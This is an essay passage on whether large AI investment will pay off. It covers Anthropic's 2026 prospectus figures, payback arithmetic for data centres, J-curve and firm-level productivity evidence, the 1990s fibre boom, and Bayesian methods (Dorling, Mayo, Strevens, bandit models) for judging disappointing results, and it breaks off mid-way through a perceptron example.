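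Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, and held a private sale alongside (Anthropic, 2026). Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before such a sale, made a leading laboratory's accounts public for the first time. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion, but nearly all of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, excludes this and other non-cash charges and calculates an operating profit of $1.62 billion, with free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

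So a laboratory can bring in more cash than it spends while its models keep improving. Whether Anthropic is profitable in the ordinary sense depends on whether shares given to staff count as an expense. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an adjusted margin of 11%, excluding share-based pay, on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Dina's article gives an operating loss of $567 million when that pay is included.

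Anthropic also spent only $482 million on capital equipment in those six months, because it rents most of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Some of the cash missing from those companies' accounts went into machines that their customers use. In return, the customers have taken on risk. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts for Anthropic. It can't cancel 70% of that, about $441 billion, which equals more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

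In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Dario Amodei explained how a laboratory could lose money every year even if its models are good investments. He described a laboratory that spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 that model earns $200 million, and the laboratory spends $1 billion training the next one. The second model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the laboratory spends $10 billion on a third. The laboratory loses $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion in those years, though the first two models each earn twice what they cost to train.

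The arithmetic is right, and it gives a fair reason not to judge a growing laboratory by its yearly loss. But a company in this position will fail if one expensive generation disappoints, because each new generation costs at least about as much as all the earlier ones combined, and usually much more. This explanation for the losses would be easy to check if laboratories published costs and revenue for each generation of models. Anthropic's prospectus gives a cruder measure, quarterly revenue per dollar of computing cost, which rose from about 0.7 at the end of 2025 to about 2.1 in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's losses widened over roughly the same period, so one laboratory's accounts can't stand in for another's.

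### A payback sum

The revenue the four big builders need to recover what they spent in 2026 depends on how long the equipment lasts, what return investors want, and how much of each dollar remains after electricity, staff and other running costs.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet puts about 60% of its capital spending into servers and 40% into data centres and networking. Applying that split to $740 billion gives $444 billion of servers and $296 billion of longer-lived assets. Suppose the servers last five years, the rest lasts twenty, and investors want 8% a year. Under the standard mortgage formula, the yearly payment that recovers a cost C over n years at a rate r is C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). That gives $111 billion a year for the servers and $30 billion for the rest, or $141 billion together. If 60 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after running costs, the companies need about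 $236 billion of extra revenue a year for five years to recover the cost of the servers and keep up the payments on the rest.

The 60% and the five years are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to both.

| Servers last | 60% left after running costs | 40% left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $236 billion a year | $353 billion a year |
| 3 years | $337 billion a year | $506 billion a year |

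This covers one year's spending. If the companies spent the same amount every year, then by the fifth year they would need enough revenue to cover five sets of servers at once, or nearly $1.2 trillion a year on the more favorable assumptions. Evercore and Bank of America already expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

That calculation looks worse than it is, though. The combined annualized revenue of AWS and Google's cloud business was $114 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. They achieved this largely with equipment bought earlier, when the four companies were spending about $113 billion a quarter, or $452 billion a year. By the same method, that lower spending requires about $145 billion of extra revenue a year. Amazon and Google alone had added most of that, without counting Microsoft's cloud or Meta's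 advertising. Not all of the new cloud revenue comes from AI, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the equipment is earning nothing.

Cloud revenue is weak evidence that AI is profitable when the customers depend on investors' money. OpenAI, for example, buys cloud capacity from Amazon and others and covers its losses with money from investors. If those investors stop funding it, some of the cloud revenue will stop too. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, one of its large customers. It reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mainly from that stake. A funder trying to work out whether AI is profitable should exclude such gains and ask how much revenue comes from customers who can pay out of their own earnings.

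### Why the electric motor took forty years

The most respectable argument for patience comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were then puzzled that companies had bought computers for two decades without any visible gain in productivity, the output a worker or firm gets from given inputs. David pointed out that the electric motor had been just as slow to raise productivity.

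Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in New York and London in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until about 1920. Factory owners had good reasons to wait, since their steam engines and buildings still worked and electricity was expensive at first.

Many factory owners who switched to electricity gained little because they kept the old layout. A steam engine turned one long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners often replaced the engine with one large electric motor and left the shaft in place. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Productivity growth in American manufacturing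 rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and David estimated statistically that the spread of these motors accounted for roughly half of that increase.

In the story, benefits come late because people have to rebuild their work around the new machine. This doesn't show that a slow start is a good sign. Many inventions started slowly and never produced large gains, but their early years are rarely studied.

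The motor's history also offers little reassurance to someone buying chips now. If AI takes forty years to pay off, as the motor did, companies will go through eight generations of five-year servers first, and the machines of 2026 will be scrapped long before the gains arrive.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, turns David's idea into growth accounting. It starts from the premise that firms adopting a new technology also have to retrain staff, redesign processes and reorganise data. These are investments, but statisticians mostly don't count them as such.

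Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them off normal work for a year to rebuild its processes around AI. Sales fall by 10%, hours stay the same, and measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten workers have produced something valuable. The next year all 100 return, and the new processes raise output per worker to 10% above the starting level. Measured productivity now overstates the firm's true productivity, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment, which nobody recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

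The size of the error depends on how fast unmeasured investment and the stock of past investment are growing. If unmeasured investment equals 2% of output and grows by 50% in a year, the statistics miss about one percentage point of output growth. If the stock earns 1% of income and grows by 20%, the statistics also wrongly count about 0.2 points of growth as higher productivity. Measured productivity growth is then about 0.8 points too low. Once the investment levels off and the stock grows large, measured productivity growth becomes too high.

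After adjusting for hidden investment tied to computers and software, the three economists estimated that productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. They inferred this investment from how far firms' stock market values exceeded what their recorded assets could explain. That is reasonable on average and over decades, but in a bubble the method would count overpricing as hidden capital. Applying it to AI companies in 2026 therefore requires a good reason to trust their share prices.

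Firms that buy a useless technology also retrain staff and disrupt their work, so a funder can't tell from a dip in productivity whether gains will follow. If the J-curve explanation is right, adopters should later pull ahead of similar firms that didn't adopt, starting with the earliest adopters. The gains should be largest where firms spent most on training and reorganisation. Firms should also keep using the technology after the novelty has gone, whereas buyers of a useless one would drop it and return to their earlier productivity.

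The J-curve also can't explain weak sales at the companies selling AI. Customers spend most heavily on the new technology at the bottom of the curve, so sellers should have strong sales then. Fast-growing cloud revenue is consistent with this. Amazon's cash drain comes from building ahead of demand, a separate bet that the J-curve is not evidence for or against.

### What firms and statisticians have found

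*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, tested for a J-curve using Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI had productivity about 1.3 percentage points lower in the short run, but over four years they tended to recover and outgrow similar firms. This fits the J-curve, though the AI was mostly earlier software for prediction and inspection. When the team corrected for promising firms being more likely to adopt AI, the estimated initial drop grew to about 60 percentage points, which is large enough to cast doubt on the correction. The later recovery may also overstate AI's benefits, because it leaves out adopters that went out of business.

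In a more recent study of the current technology, *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere examined more than 12,000 European and American firms. To guard against the same selection problem, they used the adoption rates of comparable American firms to predict which European firms would take up AI. They found that adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, with larger gains in medium and large firms and in those that had also invested in training, software and data. The larger gains among firms that made these investments are the most useful result here, because the J-curve predicts them and we would not expect them from a failed technology.

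*Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives may be unable to detect a gain of a percent or two. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, a forecast that a repeat survey in early 2029 could test.

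Studies of individual workers point the same way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found that users of AI chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, with no detectable effect on pay or hours. A 2025 trial by METR found that programmers were 19% slower with AI. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that returning participants now seemed to be about 18% faster, though the range of uncertainty included no gain. Some programmers had refused tasks they might have to do without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small.

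*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that US output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. It is higher than the 2007 to 2019 average, which the agency puts at about 1.5% a year, but roughly equal to the average since 1947 of about 2.1%.

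In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and suggested that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the harvest phase. The latest figure doesn't support this yet, but it doesn't refute it either. Suppose a third of all workers save 3% of their time and turn all of it into extra output. Output per hour rises by 1%, and if that takes three years, growth is about 0.3 points a year higher. Productivity figures vary by more than that from one year to the next and change with each revision. National statistics could therefore miss a real gain of this size, but not one large enough to justify talk of replacing half of human labour. If output per hour is still growing at about 2% a year in 2029, it will be more likely that AI's effect is modest than that the J-curve is hiding larger gains.

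### Cheap bandwidth, bankrupt builders

Even if AI greatly raises productivity, the people who paid for the data centres may not be the ones who benefit. The standard example is the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre across continents and under oceans, believing that demand was growing very fast. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET carried much of the internet's traffic, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*.

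Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, checked the claim that same year. They found that traffic was roughly doubling every year, and that it had grown about as fast as the industry said only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground.

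Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that July, after an accounting fraud came to light. Most of the new fibre lay unused, but customers benefited from lower prices. William Norton, who tracked the prices that networks pay for internet connections, found that they fell from about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 to about $5 in 2010. Cheap capacity helped make online video possible, and Google was among the companies that bought idle fibre.

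For a government or charity that counts everyone's benefits, the fibre boom may have been money well spent. An investor in Global Crossing was right about the importance of the internet and still lost nearly everything. The two would therefore need different evidence to justify the same spending. Someone who argues that AI spending will pay off because AI will transform the economy also needs to show that the companies spending the money will earn enough of it back, which the fibre companies did not.

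The AI builders are in a stronger position in some ways. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, and in October 2026 Jassy reported that customers were using new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. But signs of spare capacity have begun to appear. In early December The Information ran a headline about unsold servers and falling rental prices for Nvidia's chips. Efficiency gains that make each chip more productive also lower the price of its output, just as new ways of using light lowered the price of fibre capacity. Builders then profit only if demand grows faster than prices fall.

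In one respect, AI companies are in a worse position than the companies that laid fibre in the 1990s. Fibre laid in 1999 was still good when demand caught up years later, but a server bought in 2026 can earn revenue for perhaps five years. If customers come late, the buildings and power connections will still be usable, but these are the smaller part of the spending, and somebody will have to buy new chips.

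## How far should a disappointment lower confidence?

A funder who accepts a fair excuse for a poor result still has to decide how much the result should lower their confidence in the claim. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and odds of 1.5 convert back to a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Bayes' rule then needs one multiplication:

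> new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

The probability before the result is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior.

Suppose a funder is 60% confident that more compute will bring some new ability, and the laboratory says its next model has a 70% chance of reaching a target if that claim is true. The model misses. A miss had a 30% chance if the claim is true, and the funder thinks it had a 90% chance if the claim is false. The miss therefore multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, which lowers them from 1.5 to 0.5 and confidence from 60% to 33%. A hit would have multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7 and raised confidence to 91%.

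People arguing about a disappointment tend to discuss only how likely it was if the claim is true, but how likely it was if the claim is false matters as much. If the funder had thought a miss 30% likely either way, the miss should not have changed her confidence.

Odds also show the strength of evidence better than probabilities do. Evidence that cuts the odds to a third lowers one person's probability from 0.95 to 0.86 and another's from 0.5 to 0.25. The first person seems to have barely changed their mind, but the philosopher Jon Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calls this appearance "a kind of psychological illusion" that comes from squeezing belief into a scale from 0 to 1.

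### The moon's acceleration

Dorling wanted to know how a failed prediction should divide the blame between a theory and the auxiliary hypotheses behind the prediction. His test case was the moon, which appears to have sped up slightly over the centuries. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the whole effect, and astronomers celebrated. In the 1850s John Couch Adams, who had earlier predicted Neptune's position, found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. Newton's theory no longer matched the observations, and astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. (The tides slow the earth's rotation, which makes the moon seem to speed up.)

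Dorling showed that astronomers were not necessarily biased when they counted the same observation heavily for Newton's theory and then hardly at all against it. He gave the theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis, that nothing else was disturbing the measurement, a prior of 0.6. He then needed the chance of the observed acceleration in four cases. In this table, q is the chance that an unknown disturbance would produce an effect of the right size, and r is the share of rival theories, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, that would have predicted such an effect.

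| | Newton's theory true | Newton's theory false |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0 | r × q |
| Some disturbance | q | q |

The top left entry is zero because Newton's theory with no disturbance rules the observation out. Write h for the prior of the auxiliary hypothesis. If the theory is true, the chance of the observation is q(1 − h). If it is false, the chance is rqh + q(1 − h). Dividing the first by the second cancels q and leaves (1 − h)/(rh + 1 − h). Dividing top and bottom by (1 − h) turns h/(1 − h) into the odds on the auxiliary, so:

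> new odds on the theory = old odds ÷ (1 + r × odds on the auxiliary)

The same steps show that the odds on the auxiliary are multiplied by r and by the prior probability that the theory is false.

Dorling put r at 0.02 because most serious rivals to Newton's theory also predicted no acceleration, and the few that predicted one, such as theories in which gravity takes time to travel, usually made it far too large. The odds on Newton's theory fell from 9 to 9/1.03 = 8.74, a probability of 0.897. The odds on the auxiliary fell from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.003, a probability of about 0.003.

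The theory survived because r was small, not because it began stronger than the auxiliary. A miss does little to lower confidence in a theory when its rivals predicted the result just as poorly. To check whether the starting strengths mattered, Dorling swapped them, starting the theory at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the auxiliary fell to 0.067.

He contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers under capitalism would grow poorer. Nearly every rival theory predicted that living standards would rise, so r was close to 1. Marx also had to be almost certain of his auxiliary assumptions, or he could not have predicted a revolution. For both reasons, the failed prediction was very damaging to Marx's theory.

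A successful prediction would have raised confidence in Newton's theory far more than the failed one lowered it. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on these methods, gives Dorling's figures for the period when everyone believed Laplace and the prediction seemed to have succeeded. Confidence in the theory rose from 0.9 to 0.996, and confidence in the auxiliary rose from 0.6 to 0.964. The apparent success multiplied the odds on the theory by about thirty, while the failure divided them by 1.03, so one such success would outweigh more than a hundred such failures. The success counted for so much because the prediction was precise, and a wrong theory would rarely have matched the observation by luck.

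According to *The Duhem Problem*, Dorling thought this relaxed attitude to refutations was justified "only under certain stringent conditions", including that the theory's initial probability is well above 0.5 and that no plausible rival easily explains the result. The claim that scaling will pay off rarely meets either condition. It has well-known rivals, and many informed people would give it an initial probability near 0.5.

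### A disappointing model

In this example with invented numbers, a laboratory trains a much larger model and finds that it lacks the ability everyone had hoped for. Before the result, the funder gave a probability of 0.6 to the scaling claim that this much compute produces the ability, and also 0.6 to the auxiliary hypothesis that the laboratory trained and tested the model properly.

If r is 0.02, her odds on the claim fall from 1.5 to 1.5/(1 + 0.02 × 1.5) = 1.46, a probability of 0.59. If r is 1, they fall to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, a probability of 0.375. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a laboratory whose work she trusted more, so the auxiliary starts at 0.9.

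| Share of rival views that predicted the miss (r) | Scaling claim, from 0.6 | "Trained and tested properly", from 0.6 | Scaling claim, from 0.6, if the auxiliary began at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.13 |

A believer and a sceptic who agree on everything except r will react quite differently to the same miss, so their disagreement is about whether the sceptics predicted it. They can often settle this by reading what the sceptics wrote beforehand. Someone who said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, without naming an ability or a model size, barely predicted any particular miss, but someone who wrote that models trained mostly on text would stop improving on unfamiliar coding problems predicted a miss on those problems.

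The table can understate how far confidence should fall, because it assumes that sceptics predicted only roughly the right kind of miss. If they had all predicted the exact score, and a botched run had only a 1 in 20 chance of producing it, the result would be 20 times as likely under the rival views as under a botched run. Then r would be 20, and confidence in the claim would drop from 0.6 to about 0.05. Sceptics who want a disappointing result to change minds should therefore publish the specific score they expect.

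The last column also shows why a well-run test is worth paying for. When the funder trusts the laboratory's work, a miss that half the rivals predicted lowers her confidence in the claim to 0.21. At a laboratory known for botched runs, where her starting confidence in the auxiliary is 0.1, even a miss that every rival predicted lowers her confidence in the claim only to 0.57. Careless work makes a miss weaker evidence against the claim, so a funder who tolerates it is paying for tests that can't teach her much.

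GPT-5 was an extreme case of this, because its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. The auxiliary hypothesis "this model tests the effect of more compute" was false from the start. Its odds were therefore near zero, and the formula leaves confidence in the scaling claim unchanged, whatever the sceptics had predicted.

GPT-4.5 is harder to judge, because critics had predicted the shortage of coding data that insiders blamed for its weak coding. If the claim is "more compute brings the ability, given enough good data", the shortage is a failed auxiliary. If the claim is only "more compute brings the ability", the shortage explanation is a rival theory that predicted the miss, and r is large. Dorling noticed the same thing about Newton. Whether someone starts with 0.6 or 0.9 confidence in a theory depends partly on how much they count as part of it. A laboratory will prefer the first wording.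 A funder who is about to buy only chips should use the second, because her money depends on that claim.

### When a miss raises confidence

Even when something has gone wrong with a test, the result can fit the theory better than it fits the rivals, though the four-case table assumed otherwise. In the 1910s Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. Their result was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could find a cause. But the rival theories gave no reason to expect anything close to it, so physicists took the experiment as strong support for the idea. Quantum theory later accounted for the factor of two.

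Suppose the laboratory that forecast 26% and scored 12% had seen every smaller model score about zero. Assume that if the scaling claim is true, a flawed run has a 30% chance of a score like this and a sound run has none. If the claim is false, assume the chance is 5% for either kind of run. With starting probabilities of 0.6 that the claim is true and 0.6 that the run was sound, the chance of the result is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The odds on the claim rise from 1.5 to 3.6, and confidence in it rises to 0.78, even though the score was less than half the forecast.

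Other low scores would have lowered the funder's confidence. If the model had scored zero, as the sceptics expected, her confidence should have fallen well below 0.6. A laboratory can't claim in advance that every possible miss will count in its favour.

A success can also lower confidence. Dorling imagines a test of extrasensory perception in which the subject guesses all thousand cards correctly. Believers say that the gift is delicate and rarely works perfectly, so a perfect score is more likely if somebody cheated. Similarly, if a model gets a perfect score on a published benchmark when its own developers expected it to get half the answers right, a funder should wonder whether the answers were in the training data. The score might leave her confidence in the scaling claim unchanged, but it should lower her confidence in the benchmark.

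### "Dorling's homework problem"

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter of her book *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo compares Dorling's treatment of the moon to a homework exercise. The student knows which hypothesis scientists blamed and has to find starting probabilities that reproduce their verdict. If the theory and the auxiliary swap roles, the same arithmetic blames Newton's theory and spares the assumption about tides. In her view, the method can therefore describe any assignment of blame but can't show which one is right.

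People's prior confidence in scaling also affects judgments that it shouldn't. In the earlier example of the disappointing model, with r = 1, an investor who starts the scaling claim at 0.9 ends up giving a 13% chance that the laboratory trained and tested the model properly, while a critic who starts the claim at 0.3 gives it 51%. They have seen the same run, but they disagree about whether the grading program worked because they disagree about scaling.

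Mayo's remedy is to test the excuse separately, with methods that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether gravity bends light by the amount Einstein had predicted. One set of measurements disagreed with him, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington's belief in Einstein's theory persuaded nobody and made Newton's supporters more suspicious of him. The evidence that counted was a detailed analysis of the photographs, which showed that the mirror had distorted the images.

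She requires the excuse to pass a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the excuse if it were false. Until it does, the miss shows only that nobody can yet rule out a fault in the auxiliary. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies something much stronger, that there are positive grounds for thinking the auxiliary was false.

Mayo rejects Bayesian arithmetic for this purpose, but her demand can be expressed in it. Suppose outside engineers audit the disappointing run, and such audits are right nine times in ten, whether the run was sound or flawed.

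| | After the miss | Audit finds a fault | Audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival predicted the miss (r = 1) | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Almost none did (r = 0.02) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the audit matters a great deal and would cost very little compared with another training run. In the second row, the funder has already decided that something went wrong, so when the engineers find nothing, she mostly suspects that they missed it. An audit that erred only once in a hundred times would lower her confidence to 0.27. Only an audit that is severe in Mayo's sense can change the mind of someone who starts out putting all the blame on the run.

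Bayesians can also reply that the choice of starting numbers matters less than it seems to. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the method to William Prout's claim that atomic weights are whole numbers. They gave the claim a starting probability of 0.9 and the reliability of the measurements 0.6. The measured weight of chlorine, which was not a whole number, lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. *The Duhem Problem* objects that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical of Prout, so 0.9 is too generous. But the figures imply that the chlorine result multiplied the odds on Prout's claim by about 0.8, whatever the starting odds. A sceptic starting at 0.3 would have dropped to about 0.26. People with different priors can discuss that multiplier separately and agree on it, so a funder should ask experts for the multiplier as well as their final opinion.

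### Rivals nobody has thought of

The value of r is the hardest number to justify, because a theory's rivals include ones that nobody has invented. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, thought that estimating how well these unknown rivals would fit the evidence meant predicting "the future course of the history of science". Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesian methods but lists genuinely new theories among their open problems, since nobody can assign a prior probability to an idea before someone has thought of it.

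Salmon proposed comparing only two named theories. Their relative odds are multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under one to its probability under the other, so unknown rivals drop out of the calculation. A funder could compare "ten times the compute will bring this ability" with "this ability needs a different kind of training", and write down how likely a given score would be under each. She would learn which is more likely, though both might be wrong.

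A defender of scaling might argue that unknown rivals deserve little weight, because so many clever people have looked for a better approach and failed. Hartmann describes a theorem that supports this kind of argument. It applies if we are unsure how many alternatives exist, and if having more of them would make our theory less likely to be true and the search less likely to fail. A failed search then raises the theory's probability, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the increase. If most of the money and talent in a field goes to scaling, a failure to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

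### Strevens's alternative

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed separating two things that a failed prediction tells us. One is the bare fact that the theory and the auxiliary can't both be true. The other is whatever else the particular result suggests about either of them. His formula for the first part needs no estimate of the rivals. If t is the prior of the theory and h the prior of the auxiliary, and the two are independent, the theory's new probability is:

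> t(1 − h) ÷ (1 − th)

For the disappointing model, Strevens's formula gives 0.6 × 0.4/(1 − 0.36) = 0.375, the same as Dorling's formula when r is 1. The two formulas always agree when r is 1, because ruling out one combination of hypotheses and leaving the other three in proportion is the same as supposing that the result was equally likely under all three. For the moon, Strevens's formula would have lowered confidence in Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78 and confidence in the auxiliary only to 0.13.

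Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the separation relies on a much stronger simplification than it appears to, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two models, also favors Dorling's. In the moon case, astronomers knew that the prediction had failed, which result had occurred, and that Newton's rivals couldn't explain it. An account that ignores those last two facts discards the astronomers' most useful evidence. Strevens's figure is a sensible starting point for a funder who knows only that the forecast failed, but she should revise it when she learns who predicted what.

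His formula also guards against an abuse of Dorling's. Suppose the laboratory's forecast is as precise as the moon calculation, so that a score would match it by luck 1 time in 20, and suppose r is 0.02. A hit would raise the funder's confidence from 0.6 to about 0.98, and by her own numbers a hit has a 38% chance. Her confidence today has to equal the average of the confidences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by their chances, or she would already expect to change her mind. If x is her average confidence after a miss, then 0.38 × 0.98 + 0.62 × x = 0.6, so x is about 0.37. Some misses can lower her confidence only to 0.59, but only if others lower it well below 0.37. She makes an arithmetical mistake if she would raise her confidence to 0.98 after a hit but barely lower it after any miss.

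Outsiders may not be able to tell this mistake from good reasoning. Psychologists usually regard resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw, but Gershman (2019) uses the Bayesian account to explain it. Someone whose confidence barely drops after a bad result may be reasoning correctly from a small r. Outsiders can find out by asking for r before the result arrives.

### Years without a breakthrough

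Sometimes the disappointment is that a promised breakthrough hasn't come, without any particular failure. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) analyses a choice between a safe option with a known income and a risky project that is either good or bad. A bad project never produces anything. A good one produces a breakthrough at a random time, with the same chance in every short interval. Good and bad projects look identical until a breakthrough happens.

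Let b be the breakthrough rate, the average number of breakthroughs a year in a sound programme, so that the average wait is 1/b years. The chance that a sound programme produces nothing for t years is e^(−bt), where e is about 2.718. An unsound programme produces nothing with certainty. Bayes' rule therefore gives:

> new odds = old odds × e^(−bt)

Each row of this table starts with a confidence of 0.5.

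| What the programme promises | b per year | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any day now (average wait of six months) | 2 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | practically 0 |
| In a couple of years | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Some decade (average wait of twenty years) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Four years without a payoff nearly refute the claim that scaling will pay off "in a couple of years" but barely weaken the claim that it will pay off in "some decade". Confidence in the first claim takes about 4.4 such years to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and confidence in the second takes about 44. A programme can therefore protect its reputation by promising a payoff "sooner or later", and a funder who looks only at whether the claim has survived will favour the vaguest promise.

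She should also ask how likely each programme is to produce a breakthrough in the next few years. After four years without one, the programme with an average wait of two years has a 12% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it has an 86% chance of a breakthrough in the next four years, so its overall chance is about 10%. The programme with an average wait of twenty years has a 45% chance of being sound, but only an 18% chance of a breakthrough in that time if it is, so its overall chance is about 8%. The first programme is therefore still slightly more likely to produce a breakthrough in the next four years, even though it is much less likely to be sound.

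Most believers don't know b, the average wait if the programme is sound. Suppose the funder starts with 0.5 confidence that it is sound, and thinks b is equally likely to be two years or twenty. Four years without a breakthrough lower her confidence to 0.32. If the programme is sound, the probability that b is twenty years is now 86%. So a believer who retreats from "soon" to "eventually" isn't necessarily being dishonest, since the evidence may well require it. But the funder's chance of seeing a breakthrough within the next year has fallen from 11% to 3%, which matters more to a budget than the fall in her confidence.

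Confidence should fall with unsuccessful attempts. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, time counts only while somebody is working on the risky project. If breakthroughs come from larger training runs, a year in which the largest runs stay the same size provides little evidence about scaling. A funder could count tenfold increases in compute instead of years. If breakthroughs average one per tenfold increase, two increases without a breakthrough multiply the odds by e^(−2), the same factor as four years without one at a rate of 0.5 a year. The two sides should agree beforehand on what to count, since afterwards the believer will prefer whichever measure has risen least.

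Other laboratories' attempts count too, if all of them are testing the same claim. If three laboratories work independently, each with a rate of 0.5, sixteen months without a breakthrough lowers the odds as much as four years without one at a single laboratory. This works only if outsiders would hear of a breakthrough. The model assumes that all results are public, whereas AI companies announce their successes and keep many of their failures private. It is therefore quite informative when several companies announce no breakthrough, because each had a strong reason to announce one.

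In the model, a single breakthrough proves the project good and raises confidence to 1. Somebody who began at 0.5 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, expected a breakthrough every two years, and saw none until OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in September 2024 would have fallen to 0.32 just before o1's release. But o1 relied on a new training method as well as more compute, so it could prove the project good only for somebody whose claim, as written in 2023, had covered both.

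## What happened to earlier programmes that asked for more time?

People who defend a programme through its bad years usually point to others that recovered. Two programmes in AI and three in physics failed to deliver something their supporters had promised, and the supporters asked for patience. Three eventually achieved their goal, one did not, and the outcome of the fifth is still undecided.

### Neural networks: a proof, then a drought

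Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built an early neural network called the perceptron in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how engineers train such a network by showing it examples and adjusting the strengths of its connections whenever it gives the wrong output, rather than by giving it rules. In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the perceptron one day to walk, talk, see and be conscious of its own existence. The newspaper also reported that a first machine able to read and write was due in about a year, at a cost of $100,000. The machines Rosenblatt built learned to sort simple patterns.

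In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what these machines couldn't do. The simplest case has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should fire when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold θ. The task therefore requires all of the following:

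- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so that it fires when either input is on alone
- θ ≥ 0, so that it stays quiet when both are off
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that it stays quiet when both are on

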